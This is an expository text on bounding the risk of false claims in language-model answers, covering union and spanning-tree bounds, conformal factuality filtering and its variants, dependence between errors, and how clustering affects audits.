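Addition also shows where repairs would help most, because each claim contributes separately to the total. If nine claims contribute 0.3% each and the tenth contributes 4%, the total is 6.7%, and reducing the tenth to 1% lowers it to 3.7%. The repaired claim needs a new bound, though. A system that rewrites a claim until its score passes will sometimes stop at a wrong version that passed by luck, and a bound calibrated on first attempts doesn't account for that.

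*CGRiC* reports that its method met its risk targets in tests on question answering, summarization and reasoning, and that it abstained 31% less often than methods that accept or reject whole answers. It declined about 69 requests for every 100 that those methods declined. Some of this reduction may come from the repairs, since the other methods had to discard an answer with one bad claim.

### Subtracting the overlaps

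The sum is too high because it counts a response once for every false claim in it. An evaluator who knows how often two claims are false together can remove some of this double counting. For two claims the correction is exact. If q₁₂ is the probability that both are false, which we can call their overlap, then

any-error risk = p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂.

Sometimes logic alone determines the overlap between two claims' errors. The chemist can't have been born in Lyon but outside France, so whenever the France claim is false, the Lyon claim is false too. The overlap therefore equals the France claim's error probability, and an evaluator can drop that claim from the sum. Claims that an extractor derives from a more specific claim needn't raise the bound.

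Subtracting the overlaps can underestimate the any-error risk when there are three claims. Suppose each claim is false with probability 10% and each pair has an overlap of 6%. The sum is 30%, and subtracting all three overlaps gives 12%. This is too low because a response with three false claims is counted three times in the sum and subtracted three times, once for each pair, so it isn't counted at all. In general, a response with k errors is counted k − k(k − 1)/2 times, which is 1 for one or two errors, 0 for three and −2 for four. The count is never more than 1, so subtracting every overlap gives a lower bound on any-error risk. Li warns against mistaking it for an upper bound, which is easy to do because it is also an upper bound when there are only two claims.

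To get the exact risk, we must add back t, the probability that all three claims are false:

any-error risk = 30% − 18% + t = 12% + t.

The overlaps restrict t to between 2% and 6%. It can't exceed 6%, because the three claims can't all be false more often than two of them are. It can't be below 2%, because the first claim is false in 10 responses out of 100. The second claim is also false in 6 of those 10, and so is the third, so all three must be false in at least 2. The true risk is therefore between 14% and 18%. The table shows how the errors fall in 100 responses at each end of that range.

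| Out of 100 responses | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims false | 2 | 6 |
| Exactly two false | 12 | 0 |
| Exactly one false | 0 | 12 |
| At least one false | 14 | 18 |

In both columns, each claim is false in ten responses and each pair is false together in six. The columns differ only in how often all three claims are false at once, so no amount of data on single claims and pairs can distinguish them. Li gives a more extreme example, in which three claims are each false 50% of the time and each pair is false together 27% of the time, but the risk of at least one error can be either 73% or 96%.

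A safe correction subtracts fewer overlaps. Draw each claim as a dot and join pairs of dots with lines until all of them are connected, without ever closing a loop. Mathematicians call the result a spanning tree, and for n claims it has n − 1 lines. Then

any-error risk ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ − (the overlaps of the n − 1 joined pairs).

D. Hunter published this bound in 1976, and Li adapts it to chains of decisions by language models. The proof again works by counting. A response with k false claims enters the sum k times. At most k − 1 lines can join k dots without forming a loop, so the subtraction removes the response at most k − 1 times, and every faulty response is still counted at least once. In the three-claim example, the tree has two lines and the bound is 30% − 12% = 18%, the top of the attainable range. The product rule would give 27%.

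Any tree gives a valid bound, and the tree with the largest total overlap gives the tightest one. An evaluator can find that tree by joining the pair of claims with the largest overlap, then the pair with the next largest, and so on, skipping any pair that would close a loop.

For ordered claims, one convenient tree joins each claim to the next. The bound then equals the expected number of unbroken runs of false claims, because subtracting the pairs of neighbouring false claims leaves one count per run. This helps when mistakes trigger further mistakes. In the example with 2.2 errors per response, the union bound gives no information, but there are only about 0.55 runs per response on average, so the risk of any error is at most 55%, compared with a true risk of 40%.

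As the number of claims grows, error rates and pairwise overlaps pin down the any-error risk less tightly. In the mixture of well-known and obscure people, each pair of claims has an overlap of 1.69%. The spanning-tree bound is 50% − 9 × 1.69%, or about 35%, while the true any-error risk is 18.6%. No calculation using only these error rates and overlaps could close the gap, because they would be the same if 1.7% of biographies were wrong in all ten claims and another 33% were wrong in exactly one, which would make the risk about 35%. They would also be the same if almost every faulty biography had four errors and a few had five, which would make the risk about 12%.

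### What an audit of a real pipeline gained

The overlap between errors has to be estimated from data, and there may be too little data for the estimate to help. Li tested this on a two-stage system that classifies network traffic into five categories, then classifies an attack into four variants. Each stage gives a set of labels that should include the right one at least 95% of the time, so adding the two 5% limits on misses gives a 10% limit on the chance that either stage misses. The tests used two datasets of recorded traffic and six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

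In an earlier version of the experiment, misses at the two stages had a correlation of 0.78, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always coincide. This correlation was an artefact of the labels. In all 20,958 cases that Li checked, the second-stage label was just another name for the first-stage label, so a miss at one stage almost guaranteed a miss at the other. An evaluator who measured the correlation between the Lyon claim and the France claim would get the same artefact.

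With a separate second task, the average correlation between misses fell to 0.30. It was close to zero for all six models on one dataset (−0.04 to 0.05) and between 0.15 and 0.78 on the other. On the second dataset, the correlation was 0.51 whether the two stages used the same model or different ones, and it vanished when Li shuffled the cases. The misses are probably correlated because some traffic is hard for every model to classify.

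The next table gives the limits that different audits supported, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The larger audit had 3,500 cases per model on one dataset and 1,376 on the other. The smaller had 397 and 109, respectively.

| Method | Limit on the chance that either stage misses |
|---|---|
| Adding the two 5% allowances | 10.0% |
| Joint audit, smaller sample | 12.4% |
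| Joint audit, larger sample | 8.6% |
| Separate limits for each stage, added, larger sample | 10.6% |
| The same, minus the certified overlap | 9.9% |

A joint audit checks both stages on the same cases and counts how often at least one of them missed. With the larger sample, its limit was 13.7% tighter than the original 10%, a difference of about 1.4 percentage points. The last row shows the modular method, which combines a separate limit for each stage with a lower limit on their overlap. Its limit was 0.6% tighter than the original, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point, because each of its three estimates needs a margin for sampling error and those margins offset nearly all the benefit. The observed rate of misses was 7.3%.

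The results differed between the two datasets, which the averages don't show. The joint audit gave a limit below 10% for all six models on the dataset with correlated misses, but for only one on the other. On that other dataset, the two stages' misses hardly ever coincided, so the sum of their rates was already close to the true risk and there was little overlap to subtract.

The size of the audit matters because an evaluator must see at least one case in which both stages miss to certify any overlap at all. If the overlap is q, the evaluator needs about 3/q cases for a 95% chance of seeing one, and Li proves that no valid method can do much better. In these tests, that meant 102 to 2,966 cases, depending on the model and dataset.

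Getting the limit below the original 10% is a separate and usually harder task. The number of cases required grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true risk and the target, so halving that distance quadruples the number. By one formula, about 3,700 cases are enough for a distance of four percentage points and 15,000 for two, with 95% confidence and a 95% chance of success.

Li tested only two stages, each with a fixed list of possible labels, and did not test claims in prose. Ten claims have 45 pairs, and a valid choice of spanning tree needs lower limits on the overlaps that hold for all 45 at once. In free text it isn't clear which pairs to measure, since the third claim of one biography may be about a doctorate and the third claim of the next about a marriage. Evaluators could define overlaps between types of claim, such as birth dates and birthplaces, but only for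 types that appear together often enough to measure.

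## The case for calibrating on whole responses

Evaluators can estimate a response's risk by counting how often graded responses contain at least one false claim. They then do not need to combine the risks of individual claims or choose which pairs of claims to measure. Errors may cluster or trigger one another in any way, because the count already includes these effects.

Conformal calibration can reduce the any-error risk, whereas counting only measures it. It uses past scored examples to set a cut-off so that a new example fails with at most a chosen probability. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied it to language models in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* by deleting the least certain claims from each response. They chose the cut-off so that the remaining text would be free of false claims with, say, 80% probability.

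### How conformal factuality works

The procedure starts with a set of calibration prompts. Evaluators extract the claims from the model's answers and mark each one true or false. A scoring function also gives each claim a number, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto tried asking GPT-4 for its confidence in each claim, but got better results by sampling five more answers to the same prompt and counting how many supported the claim.

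The evaluator then finds the lowest cut-off that would remove all the false claims from each calibration response. If the filter keeps only claims that score above the cut-off, this cut-off equals the score of the response's highest-scoring false claim. For a response without false claims, the cut-off is zero.

Suppose nine calibration biographies need these cut-offs, in increasing order:

0, 0.12, 0.25, 0.31, 0.44, 0.52, 0.58, 0.71, 0.93.

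For n calibration responses and a target error probability α, the procedure takes the kth smallest value, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. With nine responses and a 20% target, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest value, 0.71, becomes the cut-off for all new responses.

Suppose the ten claims in a new biography score 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.76, 0.69, 0.60, 0.41 and 0.20. The filter keeps the first six and deletes the other four, even if the claim that scored 0.69 is true. A language model then merges the six remaining claims into a paragraph.

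### Why the guarantee holds

A cut-off of 0.71 removes every false claim from eight of the nine calibration biographies, or 89%. This share is higher than the target because the calculation counts the new biography as the tenth biography.

The new biography also needs some unknown cut-off. We assume that the ten prompts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the calibration prompts and the new one wouldn't change their joint distribution. The new biography's cut-off is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten. (Ties can only help.) With probability 8/10, it is one of the eight smallest. At most seven calibration cut-offs are then below it, so it can't exceed the eighth smallest of them, 0.71, and the filter removes all the false claims. With probability 2/10, the new biography needs a cut-off above 0.71, and at least one false claim gets through.

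The same argument works for any n and α. The probability of an error-free result is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). If the evaluator had used the seventh smallest value, the probability would have been only 70%.

The proof doesn't depend on how the claims within a response are related, because each response contributes a single number. If the model lacks information about a person and makes ten false claims in their biography, that biography still counts once. The proof doesn't require accurate scores either. With random scores, the filter would still meet the target but would delete many more true claims.

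The guarantee requires exchangeable prompts. If the calibration biographies describe Nobel laureates and the new one describes a village mayor, the new biography is more likely to need the highest cut-off of the ten, so the 80% is no longer guaranteed. Even with exchangeable prompts, the guarantee holds only on average and can fail on particular topics. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès addressed this in 2024 with cut-offs that vary with the prompt.

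The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Some sets of nine responses give a cut-off that is too low, which raises the risk for everyone who later uses it. If the prompts are drawn independently, calibrating on nine responses with a 20% target has a 7% chance of giving a cut-off whose actual risk of any error is above 40%. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 responses and tested on another 25. The share of error-free results had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits, partly because the test sets were so small.

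Small calibration sets also rule out strict targets. Nine responses can't support a target below 10%, because even the highest of the nine values gives only a 90% guarantee. A 5% target needs at least 19 graded responses, and a 1% target needs 99. With fewer, the filter has to delete everything. (Nineteen is less than the 59 error-free biographies in the earlier calculation because that calculation gave 95% confidence in a particular limit, while the conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.)

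### The original results and later use

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three sources: the people in *FActScore*, real questions to Google, and competition mathematics. They did the labelling themselves, treating subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable claims as errors. For biographies, the share of responses without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the filter kept around half of the claims. The share rose by about 15 percentage points for the Google questions, with about three quarters of the claims kept, and by a similar amount for mathematics, with about 90% kept.

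These results are for a model from the winter of 2023–24, but they show that the filter did more than refuse hard questions. At the 20% target, most biographies lost about half of their claims, and a few lost all of them. For the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, the output was a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine. This output counts as a success because it contains no false claims.

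The same procedure can control many-error risk. To allow up to two false claims in a response, the evaluator records the third-highest score among the response's false claims instead of the highest, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. Mohri and Hashimoto tried limiting the share of false claims among those kept. For biographies, they found that requiring only 70% of the remaining claims to be true kept few additional claims.

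Researchers still use the method in much the same form. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studies the same sequence of scoring, filtering and merging for models that answer from retrieved documents. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies it to 60 questions that require several documents, with error targets of 10% and 5%. Even if 59 of the questions served for calibration, the cut-off for the 5% target would be the third-highest value, so a few unusual responses could change it considerably.

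### Keeping the premises of an argument

Deleting claims one at a time works better for a biography than for a proof. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about points on a straight line. The model calculates the slope in step 1, finds another expression for it in step 2, and sets the two equal in step 3. An ordinary conformal filter deletes step 2, which is true, and keeps step 3. The reader then sees two expressions set equal, but the text has derived only one of them.

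Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, coherent factuality, which requires each claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and an accepted body of knowledge. To apply it, they have GPT-4o draw a graph of the solution, with a dot for each claim and an arrow from each premise to the claims that rely on it. At any cut-off, the filter first removes low-scoring claims and then removes every claim that relies on them, directly or indirectly.

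For each calibration response, the evaluator records the cut-off beyond which everything left is correct and properly supported, then takes the usual quantile of these cut-offs. Each response still supplies one number, so the same proof applies. The proof requires that a claim's premises in the graph are enough to support it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues can't enforce this for graphs drawn by a language model, but they found the graphs good enough in practice for the method to meet its targets. They report 90% coherent factuality while keeping at least 80% of the claims. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) cautions that the true logical dependencies may be unavailable in practice.

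Stricter targets remove far more true claims. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that with error targets below 10%, this kind of filtering can remove up to 60% of true claims. The paper's detailed results imply even larger losses. On 202 mathematics problems, GPT-5-mini's solutions had an average of 7.3 claims, and filtering to a 3% target left an average of 0.73 claims. Since 81% of the solutions contained no errors, most of the deleted claims must have been true.

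Much of the loss comes from the score, which depends on how often a claim reappears when the model solves the problem again. One correct solution with 12 claims used Vieta's formulas, which the model rarely used in its other attempts. Key steps scored zero, and the filter deleted all 12 claims.

Hittesdorf and colleagues train a better score, which combines 30 features of a claim, including its frequency, its position in the solution and its connections in the graph. A filter makes yes-or-no decisions, and a small change to the score usually changes none of them, so ordinary training methods don't show which changes would help. During training, the researchers therefore replace each decision with a smooth approximation that responds to small changes. They then use the trained score in the original filter, so the conformal guarantee still holds if the calibration responses weren't used in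 training. On the Vieta problem, the filter with the trained score kept nine of the 12 claims.

The table shows how many claims out of 7.3 each of the two scores kept on average, and how often the output with the trained score was coherent and correct.

| Error target | Claims kept, old score | Claims kept, trained score | Correct outputs, trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.73 | 1.76 | 96.6% |
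| 5% | 1.44 | 2.31 | 95.6% |
| 8% | 2.31 | 3.69 | 94.1% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 5.99 | 89.6% |

The gain at the 3% target was 141%, but the filter deleted about three quarters of the text, and the outputs narrowly missed the required 97%. At targets of 1% and 2%, there were too few faulty solutions to place the cut-off reliably, and the filter deleted everything. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark with shorter arguments, where the old score kept more claims than the new one at some targets.

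### Multiplying scores inside a calibrated procedure

In Mohri and Hashimoto's method, the cut-off a response needs depends only on its highest-scoring false claim. One confident mistake can therefore raise the cut-off far above what the other claims would require. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) use more of the claims by bringing back the product rule.

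In their method, called MACI, several language models estimate the probability that each claim is true, and a weighted average of the estimates becomes the claim's score. The system sorts the claims from most to least probable and multiplies their scores one by one, keeping claims as long as the product stays at or above a threshold τ. Suppose four claims score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. The running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.59, so a threshold of 0.80 keeps the first three claims. (The full method sometimes adds the next claim at random to hit the target more exactly.)

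If the scores were exact and errors were independent, the three claims would all be true with probability 0.85, so a threshold of 0.80 would meet a 20% error target without calibration. Noh and colleagues calibrate anyway, by finding the lowest τ that leaves only true claims in each calibration response. They then take a quantile of these values, as in the example with nine biographies.

The theorem on the error rate assumes only that the responses are exchangeable. Independence is assumed in a separate analysis of how many claims an ideal filter could keep. So a wrong independence assumption can cause the filter to remove true claims, but it can't invalidate the guarantee. If errors tend to occur together, the product usually understates the chance that all the kept claims are true, and calibration compensates by choosing a lower τ. True claims can still be lost because the same τ applies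 to many responses, and it will be too strict for some of them and too lenient for others.

The printed algorithm computes the rank from n instead of the n + 1 used in the proof. With ten calibration responses and a 20% target, it would select the eighth smallest value instead of the ninth, and the guaranteed probability would fall to 8/11, or about 73%. The experiments used 1,500 calibration responses, so the effect there was negligible.

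Other ways of combining the scores also came close to the target in tests, as the theorem predicts, but they kept different numbers of claims. For the riskiest group of medical answers at a 20% target, multiplication kept 64% of claims and two alternatives kept 60% and 54%. Noh and colleagues also gave the scoring models all of a response's claims at once, so they could account for connections between claims, but this made little difference. Either ignoring the connections lost few claims in these data, or the models couldn't use them.

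The next table compares the share of claims kept by MACI and by Mohri and Hashimoto's single-claim cut-off. Both methods met these targets on average.

| Error target | Medical, single-claim cut-off | Medical, MACI | Biographies, single-claim cut-off | Biographies, MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 71% | 2% | 43% |
| 10% | 2% | 50% | 1% | 25% |
| 5% | 1% | 30% | 1% | 13% |

Most of the improvement doesn't come from using several models. When both methods used the same frequency score, MACI still kept 49% of claims in the least risky medical answers at a 10% target, while the single-claim cut-off kept 3%.

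The 2% kept for biographies is far below the half that Mohri and Hashimoto kept in 2024 at the same target. One reason may be that the biographies in the later test, written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, were long. They averaged 27 claims, which gave each biography many chances to include a false claim with a high score. If more than a fifth of the calibration responses contain a false claim that scores near the maximum, a 20% target puts the cut-off near the maximum too, and almost no claims are kept.

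### Incomplete text and rewritten errors

A response can lose its usefulness even when the filter keeps most of its claims. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1, and got the middle term wrong. The filter removed that term's value and the incorrect total, leaving the user with the unfinished sum i + i⁻²⁵ + i. This is a reasonable result for someone who can finish the calculation, but it doesn't answer the question.

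Filtering can also leave ordinary prose with references to deleted claims. GPT-4's biography of the para-athlete Sharad Kumar explained that polio had affected one of his legs. The filter deleted this explanation, but the final version still described him as pursuing sport "despite his condition".

GPT-4 wrote these final versions by merging the surviving claims into prose. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) point out, as an objection to filtering methods, that rewriting can introduce new errors. When evaluators label only the separate claims, the guarantee covers the final text only if merging neither adds nor removes a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto told GPT-4 to add no reasoning when it merged mathematical steps, yet the final text for the sum of powers contains an equation that was not in the original answer. The equation is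 correct, but the procedure did not ensure that it would be.

A system can avoid this problem by showing users the list of surviving claims, though a list is somewhat harder to read. Alternatively, evaluators can produce a merged text for every possible cut-off, grade each one, and record the point from which all stricter versions are free of errors. Mohri and Hashimoto's general theorem covers this case because it applies to any method of weakening an answer, as long as the method's strictest setting makes no claims. This takes more work, since a response with ten claims could require grading ten texts.

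### Generating under the constraint

Emmenegger and colleagues filter whole answers instead of editing them. Their system generates several complete answers to a prompt and scores each claim on the assumption that the earlier claims are correct. It then multiplies the scores within each answer and discards answers whose product falls below a threshold. If the scores were accurate, the product would be the probability that the whole answer is correct, by the chain rule.

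The system then picks one of the remaining answers at random. The draw always includes a prepared "I don't know" reply, in case no answer passes. In the experiments, this reply had a starting weight of 10%, and each of the 20 generated answers had 4.5%. If only one answer passes, the system abstains with probability 10/14.5, or about 69%.

Real scores aren't accurate enough to trust their product directly, so the evaluator again uses graded responses to set the threshold. For each calibration prompt, the evaluator calculates the probability that the system would pick an answer containing a false claim. This probability can rise at a stricter threshold if correct answers drop out first, so the evaluator uses the highest value at the current threshold or any stricter one. The evaluator then selects the lowest threshold at which these values add up to no more than α(n + 1) − 1, where n is the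 number of calibration prompts and α is the target. With nine prompts and a 20% target, the limit is 1.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared this method with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's answers to 500 mathematics problems and its biographies of 682 people. Both methods met their targets. In mathematics, the filter left a very high share of answers incomplete once the target for error-free responses reached 60%. The new method lost less, and the answers it gave were more often complete at stricter targets.

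A judging model rated the new method's biographies higher than the filter's when the new method gave an answer, but rated the filter higher overall because abstentions scored poorly. When the new method didn't abstain, its biographies were also slightly less likely to be entirely true. As with other systems that withhold answers, the risk in the answers users read can be higher than the target.

### Making claims less specific

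A system can also make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting it. Saying that Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky is safer than naming the farm, and Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem also allows this. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that either keeps each claim, replaces it with a less specific version or deletes it. If the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but doesn't confirm the year, the system drops the year and keeps Geneva.

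They tested it on GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts, which contained 11,705 claims.

| Version | Claims kept in some form | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 11,705 | 92.3% |
| Deleting doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% |
| Making them less specific or deleting them | 11,085 | 98.7% |

Making claims less specific kept 262 claims that deletion would have removed, a modest gain. Both kinds of editing greatly reduced the risk that a response contained an unsupported claim. The original answers averaged 0.40 unsupported claims each, so by the union bound at most 40% of them contained one. The less specific answers averaged 0.07, which lowers the bound to 7%.

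However, the system's calibration limits the share of unsupported claims, not the share of responses that contain one. It chooses its thresholds so that an upper confidence limit on the unsupported share stays below 10%. The Clopper–Pearson formula for that limit treats claims as independent draws. If errors cluster within responses, the data contain less information than the number of claims suggests, and the limit can be too low. Huang and colleagues also select the thresholds and calculate the limit on the same data, and they acknowledge that the result is not a full conformal guarantee. An evaluator could get that guarantee by linking the thresholds to a single cut-off and calibrating it on whole responses.

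## Does correlation between errors raise or lower the risk?

When errors cluster within responses, Huang and colleagues' confidence limit can be too low. However, clustering usually makes a completely correct response more likely if the per-claim error rate stays the same. The earlier example, which mixes well-known and obscure people, illustrates both effects.

### Two kinds of topic with an average error rate of 5%

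In that mixture, the model gets 1% of claims wrong on nine in ten topics and 41% wrong on the rest. Errors are independent given the topic, and each biography has ten claims. Averaged over topics, both claims in a given pair are false in 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69% of biographies, compared with 0.25% if all errors were independent at 5%. Dividing this difference by its largest possible value gives the within-response correlation:

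ρ = (P(both false) − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = (0.0169 − 0.0025) / 0.0475 ≈ 0.30.

Any-error risk is the weighted average of the risks for the two kinds of topic:

0.9 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.59¹⁰) = 0.9 × 9.6% + 0.1 × 99.5% ≈ 19%.

The table compares the mixture with independent errors at the same 5% rate.

| False claims in a ten-claim biography | Independent errors | Two kinds of topic |
|---|---|---|
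| None | 59.9% | 81.4% |
| Exactly one | 31.5% | 8.6% |
| Two or more | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| Three or more | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Five or more | 0.006% | 3.9% |
| All ten | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 75,000 |

Both columns average half an error per biography. In the mixture, fewer biographies contain errors, but those that do have 2.7 on average instead of 1.2. The risk of at least one error is less than half what it would be if errors were independent, while the risk of five or more is about 600 times as high. Almost all of the risk of five or more errors comes from biographies of obscure people, 39% of which have that many.

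The 19% is also a poor guide to any particular biography. The risk is about 10% for a well-known person, and an error is almost certain for an obscure one.

Correlation makes spot checks more useful. If a reader finds that the birth date is wrong, each of the other nine claims has a 34% chance of being false, and the chance of at least one error among them is 83%. If the birth date is right, the chance of at least one error among the nine is only 14%. With independent errors it would be 37% in either case, so checking one claim would give no information about the others. A reader who finds one false claim in a biography from the mixture therefore has good reason to check the rest.

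### When the product rule is an upper bound

The mixture is an example of the general result that positive dependence makes it less likely that at least one part of a system fails and more likely that all parts fail together. Li illustrates this with two stages that each miss 5% of the time. A correlation of 0.298 lowers the chance that at least one stage misses from 9.75% to 8.3%, but raises the chance that both miss from 0.25% to 1.7%. The correlation therefore helps a chain that needs every stage to work and harms a backup system that fails only when both stages do.

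For more than two parts, the result needs a precise notion of positive dependence. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, supplied one while studying the reliability of systems with many components. They call random variables X₁, …, Xₙ associated if

Cov(f(X₁, …, Xₙ), g(X₁, …, Xₙ)) ≥ 0

for every pair of functions f and g that never decrease when one of the variables increases. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. For claims, f and g can be any two measures of how bad a response is, as long as turning a true claim into a false one never improves them. One might be the total number of errors, and another whether any of the first three claims is false.

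The result follows in a few steps. Let f be 1 if the first claim is false, and let g be 1 if all the others are false. Since their covariance can't be negative,

P(all n false) ≥ p₁ × P(claims 2 to n all false).

Repeating this step for the remaining claims gives P(all n false) ≥ p₁p₂…pₙ. Esary and colleagues also prove that the variables 1 − Xᵢ, which equal 1 for true claims, are associated whenever the Xᵢ are. The same argument then gives

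P(all n true) ≥ (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

so the product rule is an upper bound on any-error risk. It needn't be close to the true value, though. *Large deviation upper bounds for sums of positively associated indicators* (2014) notes that researchers often tacitly assume that the chance of no events is close to its value under independence. In the mixture, that assumption would give a 60% chance of an error-free biography instead of 81%.

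The product rule is an upper bound if the absence of errors in earlier claims never raises the next claim's risk above its usual rate. Association is a stronger condition, but it is often easier to justify. In the mixture, we can imagine drawing the topic's difficulty at random and then making a separate random draw for each claim. These draws are independent, and independent variables are associated. Greater difficulty never turns a false claim into a true one, so each error is a nondecreasing function of difficulty. Esary and colleagues prove that nondecreasing functions of associated variables are also associated.

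This argument assumes that a topic that is harder for one claim is no easier for any other. Suppose half of all requests concern scientists and half concern athletes. For scientists, the model gets the birthplace wrong 10% of the time and never gets the prize wrong. For athletes, the rates are reversed. Each claim is then false 5% of the time overall, but the two are never false together. The risk of at least one error is 10%, slightly above the 9.75% given by the product rule. So a common cause can make errors negatively dependent if it affects different claims in opposite ways.

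With more than two claims, pairwise correlations aren't enough to establish association either. In the riskier version of Li's three-claim example, each claim is false half the time. Out of 100 responses, 27 have three errors, 69 have exactly one and four have none. Every pair of claims has a correlation of +0.08, but any-error risk is 96%, above the product rule's 87.5%.

### When the product rule is too low

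With negative dependence, one error makes others less likely, which spreads errors over more responses. Suppose a system stores 20 facts about the chemist, one of them false, and writes each biography from ten facts picked at random. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, and if one is false, the other nine must be true. Half of the biographies include the false fact, so the any-error risk is 50%, while the product rule gives 40%.

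Sampling without replacement, as in this example, is a standard case of negative association, the counterpart of association. Joag-Dev and Proschan studied it in *Negative Association of Random Variables*. *The Pólya Web* (2026) gives the resulting inequality: the probability that all the events happen is at most the product of their probabilities. When the events are "claim i is true", an error-free response is no more likely than the product rule implies. An evaluator who can't rule out negative association needs the union bound, which gives exactly the true 50% in the example.

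### Which many-error risks rise

Positive dependence between errors doesn't always raise the risk of multiple errors. If 5% of biographies had ten errors each and the rest had none, the risk of two or more errors would be 5%, compared with 8.6% under independence. The effect also depends on how many errors are chosen as the threshold. In the mixture, the risk of two or more errors rises only slightly, to 10.0%.

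Positive association between errors can't lower their expected total harm if each further error in a response does at least as much harm as the previous one. Christofides and Vaggelatou (2004), in *A connection between supermodular ordering and positive/negative association*, proved a general comparison between associated variables and independent ones with the same individual probabilities. *Comparison results for positive supermodular dependent Markov tree distributions* (2024) describes what such a comparison implies for sums, such as the number of errors in a response. One consequence is that positive association can't lower the average number of errors in a fixed share of the worst responses. In the two-topic mixture, the worst 5% of biographies have 5.3 errors on average, compared with 2.3 under independence.

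### Can clustering make a perfect answer less likely?

Freeman and colleagues suggest that correlation between errors can either raise or lower the risk. They use p for an item's accuracy instead of its error rate, so a list of n independent items is fully correct with probability pⁿ. They state that the true probability can be lower than pⁿ when one wrong assumption makes many items wrong, and higher when one correct step makes many items right.

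The effect of correlation depends on how p was measured. If p is the average accuracy of items in finished lists and errors are positively associated, the chance that a list of n items is perfect is at least pⁿ. The average already includes the wrong items, so concentrating them in fewer lists leaves more lists perfect.

But p may have been measured under easier conditions. Suppose a model gets 90% of items right when it understands the customer's requirements. When it writes a ten-item list, it misreads a requirement 20% of the time, and its accuracy on that list falls to 30%. The next table compares the chance of a perfect list with pⁿ for the two possible values of p.

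| Calculation | Chance that all ten items are right |
|---|---|
| 0.9¹⁰, using accuracy with the requirements understood | 35% |
| True value: 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.3¹⁰ | 28% |
| 0.78¹⁰, using average accuracy in finished lists | 8% |

The true chance is below 35% because misreading lowers accuracy, while clustering alone wouldn't. It is above 8% because the extra errors are all in the same fifth of the lists. Freeman and colleagues' remark is therefore right if p excludes the misreadings, but wrong if p is the average accuracy of the finished lists.

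Errors that follow from a wrong item on the list don't change the chance of a perfect list, but the misreading in this example isn't an item on the list.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, separated the effect of earlier errors on later accuracy from the effect of length. They created tasks with only one correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices, so that a program could mark every entry without a human or model judge. They changed entries during generation and found that earlier errors led to later ones. The correctness of the whole preceding answer mattered more than that of the nearest part. Accuracy also fell by a limited amount as the answer grew longer.

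Sinha and colleagues saw both effects in their running-total task. They found that larger models were less affected by length but still made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. A larger model that doesn't reason before answering may therefore produce more answers without any errors but still produce some very bad ones.

### What correlation does to an audit

Clustering also makes a measured error rate less certain. The variance of a response's number of errors, N, is the sum of the claims' variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of claims. If all claims have error rate p and all pairs have correlation ρ, then

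Var(N) = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is 1 if errors are independent. For the mixture it is 1 + 9 × 0.303, or about 3.7. Statisticians call it the design effect, and Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent claims that would estimate p equally well. An audit of 1,000 claims from 100 biographies has an effective sample size of only about 270.

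Checking longer biographies helps little. With this correlation, 100 biographies are equivalent to at most 100/ρ, or about 330, independent claims, however many claims each contains. One claim from each of 1,000 biographies would be equivalent to 1,000 independent claims, but wouldn't show how errors cluster within a biography.

An evaluator who ignores clustering will set upper limits on the error rate that are too low. With 1,000 claims from 100 of the mixture's biographies, a 95% upper limit that treats the claims as independent falls below the true error rate of 5% in about one audit in five, when it should do so in at most one in twenty.

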